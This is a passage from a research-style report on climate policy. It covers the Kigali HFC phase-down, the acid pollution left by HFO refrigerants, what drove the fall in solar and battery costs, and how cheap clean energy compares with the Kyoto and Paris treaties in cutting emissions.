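| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies | 2024–2026 | freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

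The baseline is a country's average use of HFCs in the years shown plus a share of its old HCFC allowance, because countries still phasing out HCFCs would need HFCs to replace some of them. The share is 15 per cent for most developed countries and 65 per cent for developing ones. Countries measure use in carbon dioxide equivalents, so they can make early cuts by moving to HFCs with a lower GWP.

Developing countries have later deadlines, which gives substitutes time to become cheaper as richer countries buy them first. But their baseline years came after the agreement, so a country that used more HFCs in those years got a larger allowance. The pandemic reduced some countries' use in 2020–2022, which meant smaller allowances for them, and the members had to make a decision on this in 2023.

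The treaty's scientific panel estimated in its 2022 assessment that compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat gives 0.1°C by 2050 and up to 0.5°C by 2100. Both estimates are differences from a world without the agreement, so they depend on forecasts of how much cooling people would have bought. In that world, the Secretariat expects HFC emissions to rise from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The panel's estimate leaves out HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making HCFC-22. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), by the American environmental institute IGSD, cites the panel's estimate that HFC-23 caused 15 per cent of the warming effect of all HFCs in 2019. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone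 Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

### Ten years on

By 18 November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include the United States, China and India. Of the 22 that had not, Iran, Iraq and Qatar are in the group with the latest deadlines. From 2033, countries that have ratified must ban trade in HFCs with those that have not, which will make the gases harder for the remaining countries to buy.

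World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all members met their first targets. A single year's fall is weak evidence of a trend, especially as India's group does not face a limit until 2028. Funding for developing countries is also tighter. An expert panel estimated that they would need $1.28 to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, but in November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Australia and the United States had argued that the previous round, close to $1 billion, far exceeded what developing countries needed.

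The United States has loosened its domestic rules. The AIM Act of 2020 limits the total supply of HFCs and lets the EPA restrict their use in particular kinds of equipment. In May 2026 the agency extended the deadlines for some of that equipment, including supermarket refrigeration. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) presents the change as relief from unrealistic deadlines. Resnick reports in *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* that the delays run from two to six years, and that the EPA expects them to add emissions equivalent to 68.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. That is less than a thousandth of the 80 billion tonnes the Ozone Secretariat expects the Kigali schedule to prevent over a similar period.

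NRDC challenged the rule in court in July. Some in the industry also objected. HARDI, which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, warned that demand for HFCs would rise while the law was still shrinking the supply, according to Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*. Companies that have already paid to switch lose part of their advantage when a deadline moves.

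The European Union has gone further than the amendment requires. A 2024 regulation lowers the quantity of HFCs that companies may put on the European market to zero by 2050. An earlier directive banned refrigerants with a GWP above 150 in new car models from 2011 and in all new cars from 2017. HFC-134a was far over that limit, so carmakers needed a replacement.

### HFOs and a persistent acid

Most carmakers chose HFO-1234yf, a hydrofluoroolefin (HFO). An HFO is an HFC with a double bond between two carbon atoms. Hydroxyl radicals attack the double bond so readily that HFO-1234yf lasts less than two weeks in the air, compared with 14 years for HFC-134a, which leaves it little time to trap heat. McFarland puts its GWP 99.7 per cent below that of HFC-134a. HFO-1234yf is slightly flammable, which carmakers had to allow for.

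But nearly every molecule of HFO-1234yf that leaks ends up as trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes out of the air. The two molecules weigh almost the same, so a kilogram of leaked refrigerant produces about a kilogram of acid. HFC-134a also forms TFA, but from only a minority of its molecules, and some other HFOs form much less. TFA barely breaks down in nature, and ordinary water treatment does not remove it.

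The treaty's environmental panel has judged that the amounts of TFA likely to build up by 2100 pose a negligible risk to people and ecosystems. Manufacturers add that TFA leaves the human body quickly, unlike the best-known persistent fluorine compounds, and that refrigerants are only one of its sources. Critics reply that a safety margin based on today's concentrations offers little reassurance if the concentration can only rise. In 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed an EU-wide ban, with temporary exemptions, on a broad class of persistent fluorine chemicals that includes HFO-1234yf. German authorities have also proposed that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction.

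The two sides disagree mainly about how to treat a small risk of irreversible harm, and less about the chemistry. If TFA proved harmful in 2050, ending the use of HFOs would stop it from accumulating but would not remove what was already in the water. This is a reason to prefer propane, ammonia or carbon dioxide wherever they work at a similar cost.

Making HFOs can also affect ozone. One production route starts from carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals, on the assumption that factories would lose only 0.5 per cent of them. But *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

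### Why the members could correct the mistake

Opponents of HFCs could use the existing treaty instead of building a new institution. It already controlled the production and use of chemicals, and had a fund for poorer countries and a process for dealing with violations. In November 2025 its members used that process to suspend a member's trading rights for the first time, stopping trade in HCFCs with North Korea. Including HFCs was a legal stretch because they do not harm ozone, but the parent convention of 1985 also obliges members to guard against climate effects related to the ozone layer.

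The industry was small, knew the treaty well, and by 2013 had low-GWP substitutes to sell. McFarland's presentation says DuPont supported an HFC amendment because "Business is comfortable with the Montreal Protocol" and would get consistent rules and a predictable timetable. It also lists low-GWP options from several suppliers for each main use. Those substitutes were not yet cheap or available to everyone. Delegates to a 2015 workshop worried about supply, price and patents held by a few companies, according to C2ES, an American climate policy institute.

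Nitrous oxide shows how much the industry and the substitute mattered. It destroys ozone, and most human-caused emissions come from fertilised soil and manure. The treaty, the fund and the scientific panels are all available, but there are hundreds of millions of farmers and no cheap replacement for nitrogen fertiliser. In July 2026 Lesotho called nitrous oxide the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls and asked members only to commission further technical advice on it, then withdrew the request.

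### When the first substitute was still the right choice

HFC-134a was the right replacement for CFC-12 in cars, even judged by warming alone. A kilogram of it causes about an eighth as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-12, so leaks would have to grow nearly eightfold to cancel the gain. The 2022 assessment, as quoted by Common Dreams, estimates that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals avoids 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme case in which their use kept growing by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year. Its successor in cars, HFO-1234yf, arrived only in the 2010s. Stronger pressure might have produced it earlier, but each year of waiting would have released more CFCs, which last for decades or longer.

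The case for HFCs is weaker in home refrigerators, because propane and isobutane were practical there by 1993. A substitute should be better than both the product it replaces and the other available substitutes.

The larger mistake was to adopt HFCs without an end date or a trigger for reviewing them. Companies built factories and trained mechanics around HFCs, and each year of growth made them more expensive to replace. Accepting an imperfect substitute makes most sense when it does less damage than the old product on every measurable count and its harm is reversible. HFC-134a met both conditions, since most of what leaks today will be gone within a few decades. HFOs do less damage to the ozone layer and the climate, but the acid they leave behind makes it much less certain that their harm is reversible.

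## How solar panels and batteries became cheap

Trade restrictions and a phase-out schedule gave chemical companies a market for new refrigerants. No treaty has ever obliged a country to buy solar panels, but their price fell all the same. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) uses a price series in which panels cost about $100 per watt of output in 1975 and about 25 cents by the mid-2020s, in 2024 dollars. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) reports that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97 per cent in the three decades after they went on sale in 1991.

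### The learning curve

A learning curve describes the regular fall in a technology's unit cost with each doubling of the total amount produced. The percentage lost at each doubling is the learning rate:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^*n*

Solar panels, which the industry calls modules, have had a learning rate of about 20 per cent since the 1970s (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018, *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*). Each doubling of total output leaves 80 per cent of the previous cost, so ten doublings leave 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Ten doublings multiply total output about a thousandfold, which can happen quickly for a product that starts from almost nothing. Going from 1 to 2 megawatts lowers the cost by the same percentage as going from 1 million to 2 million, so if production causes the fall, a panel bought early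 lowers the cost more than one bought later.

Solar costs could fit a learning curve even if production did not cause them to fall. Suppose university laboratories cut the cost by 11 per cent a year regardless of how many panels factories make, while total output doubles every two years for some other reason. Each doubling then coincides with a fall in cost of about 21 per cent. The data fit a learning curve perfectly, though production contributed nothing. Lower costs can also increase production, because cheaper panels sell better. The cause matters for policy, as Gerarden (2022) points out in *Demanding Innovation*. If subsidised demand does not lead firms to innovate, governments might have done better to wait and buy the panels once they were cheap.

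### Taking the cost apart

Kavlak and her co-authors avoided the problem with an engineering model. It calculates a module's cost per watt by adding the costs of its silicon, its other materials and running the factory, dividing by the power the module delivers, and adjusting for faulty units. They applied it to 1980, 2001 and 2012, when a module cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

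Dividing such a fall among its causes is awkward because their effects multiply. If one change halves the cost and another halves it again, the cost falls by 75 per cent, although either change alone would have cut it by 50 per cent. The model divides the fall in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which each change multiplies the cost, so two halvings count equally and the shares add up to 100 per cent.

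| What changed | 1980 | 2012 | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Cost of materials other than silicon | – | – | 22% | 14% |
| Price of silicon per kg | $126 | $26 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon per cell, as a thickness including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 15% | 8% |
| Area of each wafer | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% |
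| Typical factory output per year | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% |
| Modules without faults | 75% | 95% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | – | – | −5% | 4% |

Better cells and cheaper materials account for most of the fall in module costs in the first period. In the second, factories grew 75-fold, and their size became the largest single factor. The model assumes that a factory ten times as large spends about 46 per cent less per module on labour, electricity and equipment.

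Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these changes by cause. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, as learning by doing if it came from repeating routine production, and as economies of scale if it came from bigger factories or bulk buying. Ziegler's team applied the same method to cylindrical battery cells of one standard size, which cost about $810 per kilowatt-hour of storage in the late 1990s and $210 in the early 2010s.

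| Cause | Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | about 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 12% | 14% |

The same savings can also be divided between materials and manufacturing. About half of the fall in solar costs came from cheaper silicon, more efficient use of silicon, and cheaper other materials. In batteries, cheaper materials contributed 39 per cent, changes that let a cell store more energy about 48 per cent, and larger factories and fewer rejects about 16 per cent. Larger foils raised costs slightly, offsetting a small part of these savings. Some improvements count as both materials and research. For example, battery makers used laboratory research to replace some of the cobalt in their cells with nickel and manganese, which saved money on metals.

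Research remains the largest cause in both studies under the alternative sortings they test, but the smaller shares are less certain. Learning by doing has a small share partly because it is defined narrowly. Gregory Nemet had earlier attributed 46 per cent of the fall in solar costs from 1980 to 2001 to larger factories, against 8 per cent in the later solar study, mainly because he let all costs, including materials, fall with factory size. For batteries, the share for factory costs ranges from 1 to 26 per cent. The battery data stop at 2015, and Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether scale will overtake research as it did for panels.

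The large share credited to research includes work by companies as well as public laboratories. Companies pay for research when they expect to sell the result, so subsidies to buyers can increase it. Kavlak's team assumed that private research produced half of the gain from research, in line with its share of spending. Adding the gains from scale and learning, they estimated that policies that enlarged the market produced about 60 per cent of the fall in module costs. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would be about a third. Both estimates credit policy with all the gains from scale, though some buyers would have bought panels without it. Developments outside the industry also contributed, accounting for at most 23 per cent of the fall in the same model. Until the mid-2000s, for instance, panel makers mostly used silicon wafers that computer chip makers had rejected.

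### Who paid for the expensive panels

The first buyers had no better alternative. Satellites carried solar cells from 1958, and the market on the ground overtook the market in space only around 1980. Batteries had a broader early market, because people would pay a lot for a lighter laptop or camcorder. Electronics buyers thus financed much of the work on battery cells that later went into cars. Ziegler told MIT News that research was still the biggest contributor to the fall in cost after batteries went on sale, although some analysts had expected it to become less important.

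Grid-connected panels had to compete with coal and gas, and few people would have bought them at 1990s prices without help. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 offered a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each unit of solar electricity, fixed for twenty years and far above what other power stations received. Japan introduced its own feed-in tariff after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. These schemes paid for panels that were already on sale, unlike advance purchase commitments, which are for products that do not yet exist.

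Gerarden tested whether such subsidies also changed what manufacturers did. He used quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on 15 companies with about 70 per cent of the conventional panel market, covering sales in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world. He measured innovation by the share of sunlight that a company's panels turn into electricity, which buyers can verify. He estimated how strongly subsidies raised demand in each market from sales and prices, and inferred each company's costs from market shares, assuming that companies with lower costs sell more. He then used how often companies chose to improve efficiency to infer that an improvement cost about $109 million. These estimates allowed him to simulate the industry without the subsidies.

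Without subsidies, buyers would have installed 51 per cent fewer panels over the six years, even if costs had fallen as they did. If companies in the model also innovate less because their market is smaller, the figure rises to 78 per cent, and prices fall only about a third as far. But efficiency explains only 3 to 32 per cent of the fall in production costs, depending on the statistical specification. The 78 per cent estimate assumes that subsidies lowered all other costs in the same proportion, and Gerarden calls the result "somewhat speculative".

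The assumption greatly affects the estimate. Counting only the extra demand, he estimates that removing the subsidies would have cost the world $75 billion in benefits through 2029, including those from cleaner air. The figure rises to $77 billion when he adds the measured effect on efficiency, and to $162 billion when he extends that effect to all costs. The study therefore gives strong evidence that subsidies increased panel sales, good evidence that they led companies to improve efficiency, and much weaker evidence that they caused most of the fall in price.

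### Chinese cities

Companies in China made about two-thirds of the world's panels between 2010 and 2015. Nahm (2023) argues that the industry began as an export business built mainly on local governments' investment in factories, not as a central government plan. Beijing later named solar a strategic industry, which let local officials arrange cheap loans from state-owned banks. When many European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, China's central government created a domestic market to save what had become a large industry, according to IGCC's *How solar developed from the bottom up in China*.

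The Banares-Sanchez team measured the effects of this local support. They read every Chinese solar regulation in a national legal database and found 78 city subsidies. Some paid for production, such as Hefei's offer to cover 12 per cent of the cost of a new production line, while others paid for research or for installing panels. By 2020, 43 of 358 cities had adopted at least one subsidy. The team compared each of these cities with a weighted mix of cities that never adopted one and had followed the same path beforehand. This approach combines two methods that Dugoua used separately on ozone patents.

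Solar companies in the subsidised cities filed 64 per cent more patents, or about 8 more a year in an average city. Revenue, production capacity and exports also rose, and the effect on patents lasted at least 13 years. The result was similar when the researchers weighted patents by how often later inventors cited them. They needed this check because Chinese patents are cheap to obtain, so a higher count alone might mean little. The main remaining doubt is that cities chose when to subsidise. If officials offered subsidies where they could already see that solar companies were about to grow, comparing cities with similar pasts would not remove the bias.

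A city's gain could also be its neighbour's loss if factories simply moved to where the subsidies were. To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a model in which companies in different cities compete for customers and learn from one another's inventions. In this model, the city subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices. Research subsidies gave the best return, but that ranking depends on the model because every city that subsidised research also subsidised production.

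Subsidies for installing panels had little measurable effect on patents in the cities that offered them. This is weak evidence against Gerarden, because a city that pays for installation buys many of its panels from factories elsewhere. Its money helps manufacturers across the country, including those in the comparison cities, so a comparison between cities misses much of the effect. The two estimates also need not add up to 100 per cent. Gerarden estimates the effect of removing consumer subsidies while keeping Chinese manufacturing, and the Chinese study estimates the effect of removing city subsidies while keeping foreign buyers. If each form of support made the other more productive, each could account for half of the fall or more.

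### Did anyone intend a global public good?

Cheap panels are close to a global public good, so theory predicts double free-riding, yet several countries spent heavily on them.

Germany came closest to providing such a good on purpose. The stated aim of its 2000 law was to protect the climate, though it did so by raising the share of renewable electricity in Germany, and its supporters also hoped for a domestic industry. The German subsidies pushed manufacturers to innovate, and Gerarden estimates that 86 per cent of the extra panels people bought because of this innovation were installed outside Germany, not counting panels the subsidies paid for directly. Japan imports most of its fuel and wanted another source of energy. Chinese city officials wanted factories and tax revenue, and their promotion depended partly on local growth. None of these motives required other countries to contribute.

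China's spending seems to have paid off even without counting the climate. In the model, the benefit to Chinese citizens is $1.65 for each dollar of subsidy, or about double that including the damage avoided by lower carbon emissions. In terms of the ten-country example, the subsidies were a precaution worth taking alone. Germany's return is harder to judge. Gerarden reports a consensus among earlier studies that many solar subsidies exceeded the immediate environmental benefit, so only their effect on future costs could justify them, and most of that effect occurred abroad.

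Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. In *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry*, Bradt estimates that most of the savings from experience in American rooftop solar installation come from what rival firms have learned. A company that installs more panels lowers its competitors' costs as well as its own, so it has too little reason to expand while panels are expensive.

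Banares-Sanchez and his co-authors conclude that one country's industrial policy can do much for the climate without an international agreement. Gerarden, studying the same kind of spillover, concludes that governments should coordinate. The two views are compatible because private and national motives were strong enough to make panels cheap, but were not guaranteed to do so soon. Europe's retreat after the financial crisis might have slowed the fall in prices for years if China had not had so many factories to save.

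### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Published rates of decline differ because they measure different things. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) gives a fall of 20 per cent a year since 2010 in the module portion of the cost of building a typical large solar farm. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* (2026) uses annual falls of 14 per cent for solar and 20 per cent for batteries over the past decade, and applies the solar rate to the cost of electricity. That cost also covers land, mounting frames, labour and the grid connection, which have not fallen as fast as modules. After ten years, a cost falling 20 per cent a year is 11 per cent of its starting level, compared with 22 per cent for one falling 14 per cent a year.

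A fall of 20 per cent a year is also much faster than a fall of 20 per cent per doubling. The Commission reports that annual installations grew by about 27 per cent a year. If total output grew as fast, it doubled about every three years, and a 20 per cent annual fall nearly halves the cost in that time. Modules have therefore become cheaper at more than twice the historical learning rate. Some of the fall may reflect lower profits rather than lower costs, because factories can now make far more panels than people install.

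By 2025, solar farms were the cheapest new source of daytime electricity in most places, according to the Woodwell report. The cost of solar electricity at night depends on the price of batteries. In November 2025 an Indian auction awarded contracts for round-the-clock renewable power at 4.33 rupees per kilowatt-hour, or about $49 per megawatt-hour, available 75 to 85 per cent of the time. In Abu Dhabi, a project due around 2027 will combine 5.2 gigawatts of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a steady 1 gigawatt. The Energy Transitions Commission estimates its cost at about $55 per megawatt-hour and concludes that in the sunniest regions solar with storage now matches fossil fuels on cost, day and night.

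That estimate depends on low interest rates. The project costs about $6 billion, nearly all of it spent before the plant sells any electricity, and the Commission assumes interest of 5 per cent over 30 years. At 10 per cent, which is common in poorer countries, the same plant's electricity would cost more than $80. Woodwell is more cautious about the present and describes large batteries as too expensive outside the morning and evening peaks. It starts from 2024 prices and covers the whole world, whereas the Commission's examples are large projects in places with strong sun.

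### What the forecasters expected

Official forecasts missed most of this. Each year from 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments on energy, projected how many panels the world would install, and for 15 years its projections were repeatedly too low. It projected that annual additions would level off, but they kept rising. One reason is that some of its scenarios include only existing policies, so they leave out any subsidies adopted later. They also assumed that costs would fall slowly, which led them to project slow growth.

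Engineering estimates based on how panels are made were also too cautious. In 2018 Kavlak's team calculated what modules would cost if factories became ten times larger, faults disappeared and everything else improved by a quarter. The result was 44 per cent of the 2012 level, or about 48 cents per watt. By the mid-2020s modules sold for about half that. For batteries, the American government's renewable energy laboratory published a projection in 2025 in which storage in 2050 still cost more than the lowest prices buyers were paying by the end of 2025. Comparing a typical American system with the cheapest deals anywhere is a little unfair, but the projection allowed 25 years for costs to fall.

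Extending the trend indefinitely would be the wrong way to correct this error. Woodwell Climate Research Center extends it to 2050 and projects that electricity from solar and batteries will cost 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a tenth of the cost of other mixes. By its own estimate, solar panels made only of gravel and steel would cost about 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in materials at today's efficiency. To reach 0.3 cents, panels would have to be cheaper than gravel and steel are now, or produce more electricity per kilogram.

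## Whether cheap clean energy did what climate treaties did not

Cheap solar panels help the climate only if people burn less coal, oil and gas because of them. Many people claim that this has happened on a large scale, and that falling costs have cut emissions more than the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, the two treaties meant to limit greenhouse gases. Emissions are still much higher than in 1997, so the claim is that they would otherwise have been higher still, and that cheap technology explains more of the difference than the treaties do.

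### How weakly the treaties bind

Barrett sets three tests for a climate treaty in the 2008 article. Enough countries must join (participation), members must do what they promised (compliance), and the promises must add up to large cuts (depth). A treaty can easily pass one or two of these tests. Nearly every country joined the Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent of both later treaties, and all of them complied, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

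Kyoto required industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average in 2008–2012, and in Barrett's view it failed all three tests. The United States never ratified it. China and India did, but only because it set them no limits. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, but by 2005 its emissions were 29 per cent below that. It could sell the surplus, known as "hot air", to countries that were over their limits, which could then comply without anyone emitting less. Canada promised a 6 per cent cut, but in 2005 its emissions were 25 per cent above the starting level. Gains on one test also came at the expense of another. Once the United States had pulled out, Canada and Japan ratified only after winning generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests, which reduced the treaty's depth.

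The Paris Agreement does much better on participation, with nearly 200 members. Each sets its own target and must report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. The targets are fairly deep. The Energy Transitions Commission calculates that if every country met its pledges, including distant net-zero dates, the world would emit another 855 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is less than the roughly 1,010 billion that would give an even chance of staying below 2°C. But the policies in place lead to 2.5 to 3°C of warming, so most of the problem is compliance.

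The ozone treaty's trade restrictions are hard to copy for climate because they covered a few chemicals, whereas almost every product takes energy to make. Two identical goods from the same country can also cause very different emissions, depending on where each factory gets its electricity.

### Emissions up to 2026

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4 per cent this year to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. Oil accounts for most of the projected fall. Emissions from oil are heading for a drop of 1.9 per cent after the war involving Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil tankers, while those from coal are still rising slightly.

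CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, shows that emissions fell by 3.3 per cent when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis and 5.7 per cent in the pandemic, and later rose to a new high each time.

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so over longer periods it matters whether emissions are growing more slowly, levelling off or falling. If they grow more slowly, each year still adds more than the last. If they levelled off at this year's total of 43.3 billion tonnes, which includes emissions from clearing forests, it would take less than four years to use up the remaining allowance for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 24 years to use up the allowance for 2°C. Emissions have to fall almost to zero to stop the concentration in the air from rising.

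Growth in carbon dioxide emissions has clearly slowed. *10 Years Post-Paris*, a review by the British research group ECIU, reports that total emissions rose by 18.4 per cent in the decade before the Paris Agreement and by only 1.2 per cent in the decade after it. But the total combines two different trends. Fossil emissions were 10 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2015, according to *Global fossil co₂ emissions continue a persistent rise* (2025), from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO. Land-use emissions, mainly from deforestation, averaged about a fifth less in 2016–2025 than in the decade before. This fall, which had little to do with solar panels, hid much of the increase in fossil emissions.

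The best evidence of a turning point comes from China, which produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates that Chinese emissions fell by 3.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and by 0.5 per cent over the first nine months, and that they have been flat or falling since March 2024. Output from solar, wind and nuclear plants grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand, so coal plants ran less. Electric vehicles made up 67 per cent of car sales in September, and oil use in transport fell by 9 per cent. Other causes were temporary or unrelated to clean technology. The oil crisis reduced emissions, as it had in the second quarter, when they fell by 1 per cent (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*), and a shrinking construction industry needed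 less steel and cement.

Clean power has held India's electricity emissions flat for two years, as Carbon Brief's *India's power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026) shows. But the Global Carbon Project expects the country's total fossil emissions to rise by 4.4 per cent this year.

Fossil fuel use falls when clean supply grows by more than demand does. In 2025, wind and solar met 99 per cent of the growth in electricity demand, according to data from the think tank Ember that the climate scientist Hausfather (2026) cites in *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?*. But most cars, boilers and furnaces burn fuel directly, so clean sources met a smaller share of the growth in demand for all energy. The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electricity met about 40 per cent of it. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports nearly 60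 per cent from the IEA's annual review, which counts all low-emission sources. On either figure, fossil fuels met a large part of the growth, so the world burned more of them.

### Replacement or addition

Even these figures might overstate the effect of clean energy, because they are based on the assumption that demand would have grown just as much without it. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that new energy sources have usually been added to old ones. Coal mines needed huge amounts of timber for pit props, for example, and the oil industry depended on steel made with coal.

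York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, used data on 132 countries from 1960 to 2009 to estimate how much fossil fuel use falls when countries get more energy from other sources. After allowing for income, each extra kilowatt-hour of non-fossil electricity per person went with 0.089 kilowatt-hours less fossil electricity, so it took about 11 kilowatt-hours of clean electricity to displace one from fossil fuels. For all energy, a unit of non-fossil supply displaced between 0.13 and 0.22 units of fossil fuel. York attributed the low displacement to existing infrastructure and the political power of the fossil fuel industry, and concluded that a carbon tax would work better than simply building more clean supply.

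Wind, solar and other newer sources made up less than 4 per cent of the non-fossil total in those years, so the result is mostly about dams and nuclear reactors. York acknowledged that the potential of the newer sources was hard to judge. Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, used data from 146 countries up to 2021 and still found only partial displacement, with more of it in middle-ranking economies than in the richest.

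The usual criticism is that income is a poor measure of demand. A country that is industrialising quickly builds dams, reactors and coal plants at the same time. If income per person captures only part of that growth, clean and fossil power will seem to rise together even where each dam has made a coal plant unnecessary. Hausfather points to newer research that finds each unit of wind and solar power displaces about one unit from coal and oil. It looks at year-to-year changes in 40 countries, which avoids much of this problem, but electricity demand barely responds to supply within a year, so extra wind power in a given year almost has to reduce coal use. If plentiful clean power encourages people to use more electricity over decades, annual changes would largely miss that effect. The two kinds of study partly measure different things, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

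Hausfather estimates what emissions would have been if wind, solar and geothermal power had stayed at their 2005 levels in every country, with demand unchanged and each country's own mix of coal, gas and oil filling the gap. Power stations would have emitted 16.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 instead of 13.2 billion. The difference of 3.7 billion tonnes is about a tenth of the world's fossil emissions. From 2006 to 2025, the saving adds up to about 23 billion tonnes, or 15 billion if gas alone had filled the gap and 30 billion if coal alone had.

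The main weakness is the assumption that demand would have been the same without wind and solar. If a fifth of the new wind and solar power went to uses that would not have existed without it, the saving in 2025 would still be about 3 billion tonnes. Most of the growth in demand came from uses such as industry and air conditioning in developing countries, and probably would have happened anyway, so full replacement is closer to the truth for wind and solar than York's estimate. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger figure of 10.3 billion tonnes avoided by clean electricity in 2025. That figure probably covers all clean electricity, including old dams and reactors, while Hausfather counts only growth since 2005.

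Kyoto's direct effect was smaller than any of these estimates. A 5 per cent cut in the industrial countries' emissions is less than 5 per cent of the world's emissions, and few of those countries had to do much to reach their limits.

### Who deserves the credit

Hausfather's estimate measures the effect of wind and solar farms, regardless of why people built them. People built many of them when they were expensive and governments paid the difference. There are three views on what deserves the credit, depending on how much weight one gives to those governments and the treaties behind them.

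The Energy Transitions Commission comes closest to crediting technology. It finds that clean technologies are growing because they increasingly make more economic sense than fossil fuels, and that progress is fast only where the economics are already favourable.

ECIU credits the Paris Agreement with a "transformative global impact". Since 2015, the number of countries with a framework climate law has more than tripled, and the number of climate policies has grown sevenfold. In 2015 the oil company BP expected non-fossil sources to supply 38 per cent of the world's electricity by 2035, and they passed 41 per cent in 2024. These changes followed the treaty, but it did not necessarily cause them. Simply comparing the decades before and after 2015 would mean attributing to Paris everything that changed, including slower deforestation and a fall in solar prices that had begun forty years earlier.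 The subsidies that did most to build the solar industry, in Japan, Germany and China, mostly came before Paris. Some of them may owe more to Kyoto, since Germany passed its renewable energy law less than three years after the Kyoto conference.

Others think neither has done enough. Glen Peters of CICERO, quoted by the Global Carbon Project, counts a fall in emissions as a peak only if structural change causes it, and he considers the current changes insufficient. Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, welcomes cheap solar power but expects the world to use fossil fuels for a very long time, so he wants fossil fuel producers to deal with the carbon dioxide too, according to the university's Environmental Change Institute. This view is compatible with either of the others because it concerns how far emissions still have to fall.

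Credit is hard to assign because each cause works partly through the others. Suppose a country would build 100 wind farms with both a treaty and cheap turbines, 20 with only one of them, and none with neither. Removing either the treaty or the cheap turbines would mean 80 fewer wind farms, so each could be given 80 per cent of the credit. Treaties can also lead to subsidies, which lower costs, and lower costs allow governments to make larger promises at the next conference.

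Climate researchers have no comparison group like the one in Dugoua's study of the ozone treaty, because almost every country joined the Paris Agreement and can buy the same solar panels. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that wind and solar power have cut emissions by more than Kyoto required and that countries bought them mostly for reasons no treaty could have enforced. Nobody has shown that costs would have fallen without government policy, and Gerarden's simulations suggest they would have fallen much less.

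### Companies and voters with something to lose

Cheap technology may also help by changing politics. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015) that governments do better to support clean industries before taxing carbon. A carbon tax meets immediate opposition, while the people it benefits are scattered or not yet born. A subsidy for wind farms provides income to manufacturers, installers and landowners, who will later support stricter rules. In *Technology as a Driver of Climate and Energy Politics* (2017), Tobias Schmidt and Sebastian Sewerin similarly treat technological change as both a result of earlier political decisions and a cause of later ones, so a government's choice of which technology to support also affects who will support its later policies.

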